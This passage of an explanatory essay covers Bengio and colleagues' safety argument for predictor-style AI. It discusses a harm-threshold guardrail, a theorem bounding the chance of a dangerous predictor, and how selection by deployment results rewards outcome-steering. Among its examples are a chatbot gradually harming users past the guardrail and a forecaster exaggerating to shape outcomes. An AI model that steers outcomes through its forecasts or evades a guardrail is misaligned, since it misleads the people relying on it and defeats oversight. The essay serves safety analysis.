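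The scaffold also has a guardrail that uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a threshold, the guardrail withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would and a 30% chance that releasing this estimate would cause harm, so the system gives no answer. The guardrail would not block the 70% forecast in intensive care if patients without a forecast also get no extra care.

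### What the safety proof assumes

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. Their theorem says that at any point in training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Suppose randomly initialized predictors are grouped by their training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share within any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof only averages over the groups, so the result depends on whether C and R are small, and neither can be calculated directly in practice.

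The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 of its messages to each. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem does not assume independence. If, for instance, a single misconception about psychological harm caused all the errors and 1% of predictors had it, the probability would be 1%. Their appendix similarly notes, in geometric terms, that the estimate can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that hardly affect the loss.

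The argument for a small C relies on consequence-invariance. If the training signal doesn't point towards harmful predictors, training could favour them only if they were accidentally linked to something it does reward, such as accuracy. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* discusses one possible link, the objection that the model that best fits the data may well pursue goals because such systems are more general than collections of simple rules. A commenter replies that developers normally fit predictors to past observations and then extrapolate, without starting from an agent that wants its predictions to match reality. That doesn't rule out a goal-directed model that fits the past equally well. Bengio and colleagues answer that even such a model would have to make a coordinated pattern of errors to do harm.

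The argument also depends on premises outside the theorem. A perfectly trained predictor must be safe behind the guardrail, and nobody can have selected the data to produce harmful predictions. The argument does not cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by missing data, or interactions between several predictors. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the argument by searching for dangerous predictors among models with similar losses. Finding many such predictors would refute a proposed value of R, but finding none would not prove that R is small.

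### Later versions and selection by results

A fixed dataset becomes outdated, so Bengio and colleagues allow later training runs to add the observed consequences of earlier predictions as ordinary records. If the bank simply fitted a new model to these records, it would again be retraining on outcomes that earlier forecasts had influenced, even though no single run would reward the model for influencing them. If the predictor is also given the forecast that the bank used, it can learn how default rates respond to forecasts, provided that the forecasts varied.

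Choosing between versions of a model by their results after deployment would bring back the incentive to steer outcomes. Bengio and colleagues rule out choosing a saved version by its error after deployment, or letting outcomes after deployment shape the selection of future predictors. This rule would be hard for a company to follow, because companies normally replace models that perform badly in use. Scoring models on hidden forecasts, which nobody reads, is a way to use new evidence without rewarding influence. On loans with hidden forecasts, a model that forecasts 80% for borrowers with a poor record has a loss of 0.22, compared with 0.21 for one that forecasts 70%. After deployment, the model that forecasts 80% has the lower loss, 0.184 compared with 0.194.

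The requirement applies to developers, but customers also select models. Hudson lists economic competition among the pressures that can favour steering. If lenders buy whichever forecaster has the lowest average loss in use, one that exaggerates to 83.3% will beat one that gives the accurate 75%, with a loss of 0.1833 against 0.1875. The difference is so small that chance would usually decide the comparison unless lenders had tens of thousands of loans to judge by. If the influence were 0.3 instead of 0.2, the gap between the best-scoring and the accurate forecaster would be more than four times as large. Lenders could avoid rewarding exaggeration by comparing forecasts with actual default rates.
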